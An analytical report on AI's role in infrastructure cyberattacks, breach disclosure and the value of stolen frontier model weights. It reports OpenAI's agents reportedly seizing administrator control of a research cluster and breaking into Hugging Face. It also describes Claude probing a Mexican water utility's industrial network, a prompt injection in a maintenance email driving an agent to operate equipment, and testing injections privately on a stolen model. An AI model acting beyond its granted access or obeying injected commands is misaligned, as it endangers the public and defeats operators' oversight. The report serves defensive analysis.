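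The campaign belongs on the first step, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the hackers tried to enter operational technology. Breaching a chemical manufacturer, for example, could be serious espionage without helping the hackers reach the chemicals.

Anthropic later argued that software that lets a model link the stages of an attack without supervision would become a better sign of a dangerous attacker than the techniques the attacker asks the model for. A state-sponsored group built its own software of this kind in 2025, and by July 2026 anyone could download a similar tool called ARTEX.

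### Claude tries to enter a water utility

The best-documented case of an attacker approaching operational technology happened in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker breached nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at the city's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 items, most of them AI-written malicious scripts.

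The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial one, recognised that it might give access to the utility's machinery, and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had previously shown no interest in industrial systems and little knowledge of them. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the industrial systems.

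The case shows how AI can point an ordinary intruder towards industrial equipment. Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access, which Dragos says usually takes considerably longer. It also wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line program for moving through the network. But Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, and wrote that AI models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

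Dragos concludes that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that utilities also need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, and a single password was enough to stop the attack in Monterrey. The advice is still reasonable, because Claude would have needed only one correct guess, and many utilities have equipment with default passwords or none.

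OpenAI said that the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise stolen material, which security staff also do for legitimate reasons, and that it had banned the accounts (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

### AI-written programs on industrial controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). NSA published the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), jointly with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. PLCs are small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a stored program and send commands to equipment such as pumps and valves.

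The attackers searched the internet for controllers with old software or weak passwords, then used AI to write programs that looked like ordinary monitoring tools. The programs could read and change a controller's memory, which holds values such as the level to which a pump should fill a tank. If an intruder changes such a value, the controller may act on it as though an engineer had entered it.

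The agencies report that the attackers were reading and writing data, "potentially for reconnaissance, capability testing, or pre-positioning" for a later attack. They do not describe any resulting physical damage, and they list consequences such as accidents and broken equipment only as possibilities. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes mostly reconnaissance and testing, without confirmed destruction.

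The advisory does not give the number of victims, identify the attackers or explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the programs. It also does not make clear how many of the changes were made on controllers running real equipment. The campaign therefore belongs on the second step, though less certainly than the Monterrey case belongs on the first. The agencies published nothing from which to judge the scale of the attacks, so TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* went too far when its headline described attacks on US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

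Other attackers have reached operational technology without any reported help from AI. In July 2026 someone attacked the industrial systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and there were signs of Iranian involvement. Drives & Controls (2026) mentions attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, CISA's Chris Butera said hackers linked to Beijing were settling into industrial systems so they could disrupt them when they chose. If these hackers are already inside, AI would mainly help them understand what they have found.

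### Did AI help spoil the food in French supermarkets?

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators and freezers across France. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said they had taken over controllers at around 700 sites, from supermarkets to butcher shops. They also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out, and one supermarket owner estimated the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

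A second wave hit 10 other European countries in November. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) reports that nobody had yet blamed a particular group for it. Around the same time, staff at a French blood bank had to move blood when its refrigeration failed after a hack.

France attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, citing the servers the hackers used, similarities to the unit's earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi. Iran rejected the "baseless and malicious allegations", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

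The claim that AI was involved comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he said on 12 November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attack, but that he offered no evidence and Chinese state media denied it. The hackers may have used a chatbot, as many programmers do, but they had little need for one. Security experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software.

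The French attack also required little engineering knowledge, since it is obvious that ice cream melts in a warm freezer. Many industrial processes are harder to understand. At an Israeli food plant, an intruder held the valves of a refrigeration system open so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers usually lack this kind of knowledge, since sending a command to a controller has been easy for years.

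The failed ZionSiphon attack supports this argument. ZionSiphon is a malicious program that was supposed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli water treatment plants. Its developers finished the part that spreads the program but not the part that operates the equipment, and an error made it delete itself before it could do anything.

AI might supply some of the missing knowledge, since a model can explain a valve diagram to someone who has never worked in a plant. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on research that found a similar trend. This was not tested in Monterrey, where Claude recognised an important server but never got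 far enough to decide which valve to open.

### The data centres that run AI

Intruders have reached the computers inside AI data centres at least twice. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's research clusters, and in October attackers ran their own work on Fireworks AI's development machines. Both incidents belong on the first step, because the intruders controlled computers but did not touch the equipment that powers or cools them.

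That equipment would be the obvious route to physical disruption. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so an attacker who interfered with a data centre's cooling, as the hackers did with French refrigerators, could force the centre to shut down. The chips would probably survive, because they slow down or switch off when they overheat, but everyone who depended on the models running there would lose access. As hospitals and utilities come to rely on a few large AI providers, an attack on one building could interrupt services in many places.

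### Could a compromised model cause physical harm?

So far, attackers have used AI against infrastructure from outside. A utility or hospital faces a different danger if it relies on a model that someone has corrupted through prompt injection or poisoned training data. Whether this could hurt anyone depends mainly on the safeguards between the model's output and the equipment.

A person often decides whether to act on a model's output. A power company can use a model to forecast demand, a water utility to look for leaks, and a hospital to flag suspicious scans. If the power company's model predicted that a city would need no electricity tomorrow, the staff would ignore it. A subtle error is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. A hospital model that missed one kind of tumour in a few patients could do harm for months.

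In other cases the model adjusts the equipment directly. Suppose a water utility lets a model set the chlorine dose, which is normally 1 milligram per litre. The controller caps the dose at 2 milligrams, and a separate sensor shuts off the supply at 4. If a compromised model set the dose to 20 milligrams, the controller would deliver only 2, which would not poison anyone. But if the controller also allowed a dose of zero, the model could stop disinfecting the water without triggering either safeguard. Engineers would also need to set a minimum dose and install an alarm that did not depend on the model.

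Such limits protect people only if the attacker cannot change them too. The Siemens controllers that attackers targeted in 2026 include some that run safety functions, such as emergency shutdowns. An intruder who controlled both the AI model and the safety controller could remove the limit before sending the dangerous command. A mechanical safeguard, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, is harder to defeat because it has no software.

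Sabotage through bad advice has an old precedent. Researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered fast16, a program whose main parts date from 2005. It changed the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery, and one part of it became active only when someone simulated the extreme compression that occurs in a nuclear weapon. Engineers received wrong answers with no sign of a problem. Fast16 contained no AI, but a backdoored model could work in much the same way.

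CISA and its foreign partners published guidance in 2025 for infrastructure operators that use AI in operational technology. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK added advice in April 2026 on AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence. The 2026 guidance covers risks such as excessive privileges, poor configuration and unexpected behaviour, and recommends introducing agents gradually and under human oversight. CISA advises operators not to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

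This advice addresses the most dangerous arrangement, in which one agent can both read outside messages and send commands to machinery. A prompt injection in a maintenance email could then make the agent operate the equipment without anyone breaking into the plant. If the agent can only read the plant's data and suggest changes, the same email produces a strange suggestion that an engineer can reject. The drawback is that an engineer has to review the suggestions, and utilities usually want the agent in order to save that engineer's time.

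## How complete is the public record of breaches?

The public record covers breaches that harm identifiable customers or cause visible damage fairly well, but it covers the quiet copying of valuable files poorly. Outsiders learn of breaches from companies, courts, journalists, security researchers and governments, none of whom have to publish everything they know. The large databases of AI incidents mostly collect what these sources have already made public, and few of their entries concern security.

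### Who reveals a breach?

The company that suffered a breach usually knows the most about it, but has reason to say little because publicity can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Companies generally have to notify people whose personal records they lose, and because of this requirement, states published counts of the Uber drivers affected by the Fireworks breach. The requirement does not cover the loss of a chip design or a model's weights.

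Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these companies' filings with 1,901 AI incidents that involved them. The companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7 percent. Most of the incidents were not security breaches, so this is not a disclosure rate for hacks, but it shows how little companies disclose under the materiality test. A theft could matter to national security and still be too small to concern the shareholders of a company like Alphabet. The study also left out privately held companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

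Court cases can reveal information that a company has withheld. California's investigators, for example, learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public, all involving a loss of control over agents. But plaintiffs and prosecutors choose the facts that help them win, and a government may decide not to prosecute a spy if a trial would show how it caught them.

Journalists are often the first to report a breach, as Bloomberg was with the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview. They depend on sources who may want to embarrass a rival or influence policy, and readers can't question an anonymous official.

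Security researchers tend to publish the most technical detail, but many of them sell protection against the problems they find, and they can only study systems they can access. For example, Xint could test OpenAI's models through an ordinary account, but not the servers that hold the weights.

Governments can compare reports from many victims and add secret intelligence, but they often withhold the details that would let outsiders judge the scale of breaches. For example, when US agencies warned about attacks on Siemens controllers, they did not say how many victims there were.

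### How long does the news take?

The table compares four cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Began | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding's copying of Google files | 21 May 2022 | By December 2023 | March 2024, about 22 months after the copying began |
| Outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About two weeks later | Bloomberg's report after about two weeks; Anthropic's risk report after 18 weeks |
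| AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Loss of Uber drivers' data through Fireworks | 7 October 2026 | Fireworks had found misuse of its credentials on 6 October | 9 October, reporting no evidence of access to personal data; a longer list of losses on 9 November |

The Mythos dates assume that Bloomberg and Anthropic described the same episode, which is likely but unconfirmed.

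Fireworks made the fastest announcement, two days after the intruder read Uber's data, but did not mention the loss of drivers' personal details. Ding's copying took longest to emerge, and he was trying to avoid notice, as a spy would. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but first announcements are clearly not always complete.

Delays of months are common for AI incidents in general. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed it, among cases where they knew both dates. In a quarter of these cases, the gap was more than 485 days. These figures include only incidents that somebody eventually reported, so they don't measure how many remain hidden.

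### What do the incident databases count?

The AI Incident Database is a public collection to which anyone can submit reports. In March 2026 it held 1,366 distinct incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

The database's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). That definition fits a robotaxi crash better than a theft of model weights, which may harm nobody for years. It also fits poorly when hackers steal an AI company's customer list and no AI system is involved.

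Few entries concern security. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) puts 11 of them (7 percent) in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and 27 in a group for scams and impersonation. The 11 include a Meta support chatbot that reportedly let people take over well-known Instagram accounts, a trading bot that someone reportedly tricked into transferring $200,000 in tokens, and a Brazilian court petition with hidden instructions for the court's AI system.

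Even these proportions are a weak guide to how common each kind of incident is. Atherton explains that reports about Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage for earlier cases, which produced a cluster of entries from one small country. A similar search for stolen API keys could make security incidents look much more common even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify every incident in the database. Most of the incidents it attributes to malicious people are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and only 2 percent of all incidents arose before the AI system was released. Theft and poisoning may well happen before release, when outsiders are least likely to notice. The classifications are also approximate. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two human experts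 rated the severity of harm in 10 incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even experts may disagree about how serious an incident was.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news stories automatically. It held about 19,565 "incidents and hazards" in early December 2026, some 2,500 more than in mid-September. A hazard is something that could plausibly cause harm, so a prediction can qualify. Of 18 consecutive entries dated 1 or 2 December, seven were warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. Four described actual cyberattacks or exposed data, and all four involved AI as the tool rather than the target.

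Allmendinger and colleagues removed the monitor's entries that involved no actual harm and merged duplicates. That left 6,129 incidents since 2016 that were not already in the other two databases they used. The monitor's headline total is therefore a poor measure of how much harm AI has done, let alone of how many AI systems attackers have breached.

MITRE ATLAS is more relevant to security. It is the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, illustrated with documented cases. One study cited by Krawczyk and colleagues found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined. Krawczyk and colleagues consider these two collections the most mature and reliable, but conclude that the available sources remain incomplete. ATLAS omits five types of attack that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, including training a model further to make it misbehave.

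MITRE runs a site where companies can report attacks on AI confidentially, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Confidentiality may persuade companies to report more attacks, but confidential reports don't add to the public record.

Software flaws go into separate, far larger databases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) draws on 6,297 security entries from three of them, compared with 342 entries from a collection of AI harms. The study calls all of these entries "incidents", but a record of a flaw and its repair does not show that anyone exploited the flaw, so counting such records as breaches would inflate the number of breaches.

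### Would anyone know if a state had stolen a model?

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that no state has stolen any. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer's service runs as usual. The main trace is the transfer itself, which the developer may not have logged. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret, since revealing it would prompt the developer to block the route it used and might bring sanctions.

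The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a real theft would be to become public:

revised estimate = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is an analyst's estimate of the probability of a theft before considering the lack of a public report, and d is the chance that a real theft would have become public by now. Suppose p is 20 percent. If d is 90 percent, the lack of a report lowers the estimate to about 2 percent, which nearly rules out a theft. If the developer instead has a 30 percent chance of noticing a theft, and a noticed theft has a 50 percent chance of becoming public, d is 15 percent and the estimate falls only to 17.5 percent. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a frontier developer.

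The chance that a theft becomes public depends heavily on who the thief is. Criminals who want to sell a model have to tell buyers about it, and someone who wants to embarrass a developer will post the file. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model became known because copies circulated. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no one has posted a current frontier model online, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence service is running a stolen copy on a closed network.

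A theft in 2026 may not be public yet, since Ding's took almost two years to surface. It could still be revealed by defectors, leaked documents or a rival intelligence service, and a foreign model that behaved suspiciously like a stolen one would attract attention. A lack of reported thefts would therefore be more reassuring after ten years than after one.

*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents, because so much harm goes unreported. This is sensible for common harms such as deepfake scams, but the lower bound for state thefts of frontier model weights is zero, so the true number could be almost anything.

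### How do alarming figures spread?

Security companies have an incentive to overstate the problem, because they sell more when customers are worried and startling percentages attract press coverage. OECD's *AI Drives Majority of Global Security Breaches in 2026* (2026), an entry in the automated monitor, summarises a survey by Gigamon, which sells network monitoring, that found AI was involved in 83 percent of reported breaches. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) summarises a survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 59.2 percent of respondents said they had experienced AI-driven deception in the past year. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a fraudulent email, so such answers partly measure what people believe about AI.

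Secondary sources can also misreport figures about breaches. IBM sponsored a study of 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. In 13 percent of them, or about 78, the breach involved an AI model or application. Of those 78 or so, 97 percent lacked proper controls on access to their AI. Aona, itself a security vendor, warns that neither percentage applies to organisations in general. Yet ThreatCluster's *AI-Related Security Incidents Surge in 2025*, a summary on a news aggregator, stated that 97 percent of organisations had faced AI-related security incidents. That is more than seven times the study's 13 percent, which itself covered only organisations that had suffered a breach.

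Officials can also benefit from raising alarm, because a foreign threat helps justify sanctions, export controls and larger budgets. The US treasury secretary said, without offering evidence, that Iran had used a Chinese model to attack French refrigerators.

Exaggeration mostly inflates the number of ordinary attacks in which someone is said to have used AI, while secrecy mostly hides thefts from AI developers. The two errors therefore don't cancel out, and discounting alarming claims reveals nothing about the thefts that nobody reported.

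### What must developers report?

New laws require some reports to governments, but most of the contents will stay confidential.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
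| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | The state, within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | Individual reports go to officials |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities, generally within 15 days, or two days for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
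| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | No duty to publish |

SB 53 does not cover every theft of a frontier model's weights. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a foreign state copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer might therefore not have to report the theft under these provisions, even if it knew about it.

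The EU comes closer to covering such a case. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, according to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack, so it doesn't apply to a theft that goes undetected. Members of the public can also submit reports. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) adds that even the versions lawmakers receive may omit whatever companies call trade secrets.

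From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of reported incidents each year, omitting anything that would compromise a developer's security or national security. A low total could mean that few incidents occurred, or that developers missed incidents or judged that they fell outside the definition.

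## What would a state gain from stealing a leading model?

A state that stole a frontier model would probably have a better model than its own developers could build, but only for a few months. It could still do serious damage in that time, because leading models have become good at hacking and an intruder can keep access to a network long after the break-in. The advantage would last longer if the state could steal each new model as it appeared or took research results that stay useful for years.

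### What a stolen copy provides

A state that steals a leading model saves the money and time needed to develop one. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The thief also avoids the failed experiments, but still needs hardware to run the model.

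The state could also use the model in private and without its safeguards. Anthropic would not have noticed the espionage campaign of 2025 if the hackers had been running a stolen copy of Claude. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A state that stole a model's weights would have the same freedom.

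A stolen copy would also help the thief attack organisations that rely on the model. Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to read incoming email. Without a copy of the model, an attacker has to try prompt injections on the ministry itself or through an account that the developer monitors, and each failure may raise an alarm. With a copy, the attacker can test many emails in private and send only one that works on the copy. That email might still fail, because the ministry may have added filters or trained its version further. But the copy is useful even if the thief's own models are as good or better, and it stays useful for as long as the ministry keeps using that version of the model.

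Finally, a state that stole an unreleased American model would learn early what it can do. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the most valuable targets because they are the most advanced. It warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about them than American security officials do.

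### How well leading models hack

AISI tests hacking ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. AISI found that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. By the middle of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. No staff defend the simulated network, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company.

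The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports results from another test, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. The models with the strongest hacking skills achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 samples on average.

Developers have also trained special versions of their models for security work and restricted who can use them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own test, it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding previously unknown flaws and judging how serious they are. If that result is right, the restricted version would be more valuable for a hostile state to steal.

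A leading intelligence service already employs people who can find software flaws and break into networks, so a stolen model would mainly let it attack more targets at once. A small state or a criminal group would gain more new capabilities but would have a harder time stealing the model.

### An estimate of what the theft is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are secret, by an average of four months on this index since January 2026. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so this gap is a rough guide to how far China is behind.

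A simple estimate of a stolen model's value needs four assumptions:

- The thief's own best models trail the frontier by four months.
- The frontier rises steadily by 15 points a year.
- The thief takes the best model available at the time and can run it.
- The theft does not speed up the thief's own research.

The gain on the day of the theft is then:

15 points a year × 4/12 of a year = 5 points

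Five points is about the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6. The thief's own developers would reach the stolen model's level after four months, so the advantage would shrink from five points to zero over that time, averaging 2.5 points.

The assumed growth rate fits Epoch's scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of February 2025, scored 142, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157 a year later. But Epoch measured an average gap of eight points between open and closed models, which would take more than six months to close at 15 points a year. The mismatch probably arises because leading models improve in jumps, and the gap is widest just after one. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in its table, is 148 to 159, which is wider than a gap of five to eight points.

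The size of the lag matters more than these details. In 2025, The Cipher Brief cited expert estimates that China was seven to ten months behind, which would make a stolen model worth about 9 to 12.5 points. Stealing a model before its release would also increase the gain. If the developer had finished it three months before release, the thief would gain seven months instead of four, or almost 9 points.

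The least realistic assumption is that theft would not speed up the thief's research. A state with the weights could distil the model as much as it liked, without the fake accounts that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of using. It could also use the model to write code and run experiments for the state's own developers. The estimate is therefore probably too low for a state with a strong AI industry.

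### What four months of insights are worth

Stolen algorithmic insights require a different calculation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Four months of insights would therefore be worth:

3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4 times the computing power

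With four months of the leader's insights, a developer with 100,000 chips could do training work that would previously have taken about 144,000. This assumes that the trend has continued since 2023 and that the thief obtains everything the leader learned in those four months, none of which the thief already knew.

Insights alone would not close the gap. The computing power that leading developers use for training has grown about fivefold a year, or 1.7 times in four months. A state four months behind in both insights and computing power would need about 2.5 times as much effective computing power to catch up (1.4 from insights × 1.7 from computing power). If each doubling adds the same number of points to Epoch's index, the insights would account for about two of the five points.

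However, those two points could last longer than the five from stolen weights, because a stolen method benefits the thief until its own researchers would have discovered it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A rival that had stolen the technique before it was published could have applied it to every language model it trained.

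### Why one short window may be enough

A network intrusion can last much longer than the advantage a state gains from a stolen model. If a state used the model to break into a power company's network in the first week after the theft, it might still have access a year later, when its own models were just as good. It could also still have any documents it had stolen.

The theft would also take away some of the time developers try to give defenders to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to their best hacking models so that security teams can find and repair flaws before others have similar tools. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as the same kind of preparation time. A thief who took the model on its first day would start looking for flaws at the same time as the defenders, who also have to test and install every repair.

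Some defenders are much slower than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the researcher Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Four months might give a large software company enough time to fix its products, but many of its customers would still be running old versions.

### What repeated theft would change

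A state that can steal one model may be able to steal the next. The table shows how many points behind the frontier the state would be, using the same assumptions as the estimate above.

| Months after the first theft | No theft | One theft | A theft every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |

A single theft helps the state only temporarily. Stealing the leading model every two months would keep the state an average of 1.25 points, or one month, behind the leader. The leader would pay for nearly all the research but keep little of the advantage.

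Repeated theft is also riskier for the thief, because each transfer gives the developer another chance to notice. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of discovery, the state would have only a 26 percent chance of completing six undetected. The state might therefore save its access for a model that was unusually good at something it needed.

### Could the thief run the model?

A state needs chips to run a stolen model, and US export controls limit which chips China can buy. How much this limit matters depends on what the state wants to do with the model.

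Running one copy of a stolen model takes fairly few chips. A model with 8 trillion parameters, the reported size of Claude Mythos, fills 8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, 40 chips could store it, with some more needed for working memory. The Chinese company Moonshot already has a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Chinese engineers know how to handle models of roughly this scale.

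The number of chips also limits how many attacks the state could run. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempted attack on its simulated network. If one copy of the stolen model could process 10,000 tokens per second, each attempt would take just under three hours, and the state could make about 1,000 attempts in four months. That capacity would be enough for a serious espionage campaign, but far too little to provide the model to a country's businesses and civil servants.

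A shortage of chips would also make each attack less effective. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect when it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens. The hacking tasks that the model could complete half the time went from those that would take human experts 3.1 hours to those that would take 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

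The Cipher Brief suggests that a state short of chips could steal a large model and distil its abilities into smaller ones that need fewer chips. DeepSeek has already distilled its own R1 model in this way. The smaller models would probably be less capable, but the state could reserve the original for the hardest targets.

A shortage of chips would limit a thief's use of stolen algorithmic insights more than its use of a stolen model, because training a large model takes far more chips than running one. But a thief without enough chips could still sell the insights to a better-equipped developer.

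### Are open-weight models already good enough?

If anyone can download a model that hacks almost as well as the best closed ones, a state has less reason to steal one. In November 2026 Wired reported on tests that seem to support this argument, run by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals built two simulated company networks. Models had to break into the first through a public website, and in the second they had to compromise one company to reach another.

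A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81 percent of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with OpenAI's model.

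The difference was larger in the second scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87 percent) and DeepSeek achieved 21. OpenAI's model scored better there than it did overall, although the scenario was supposed to be harder. Two simulated networks are too few to rank the models precisely.

Other researchers have measured the gap in months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table compares his result with the others.

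| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | A long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking tasks timed against human experts | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

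AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up. But its comparison only included closed models released up to February 2026. AISI warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the large jumps it saw in April from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference on the hardest tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, but it never achieved the most serious outcome in its 41 samples, while the leading models averaged 20. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, although it said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

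Open-weight models are therefore good enough for many attacks on poorly defended targets. A state would gain most from a stolen model when it needs a new way into well-protected software, and that advantage would probably last four to seven months. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

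### Can security cost more than the theft?

If strict security slows a developer's research enough, rivals could catch up without stealing anything. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of this slowdown, but the same estimate shows roughly how large it would have to be. If security slows the leader by 10 percent, from 15 points a year to 13.5, while its rival keeps gaining 15, the leader's five-point lead disappears after three years and four months. If security slows the leader by 25 percent, the lead lasts 16 months.

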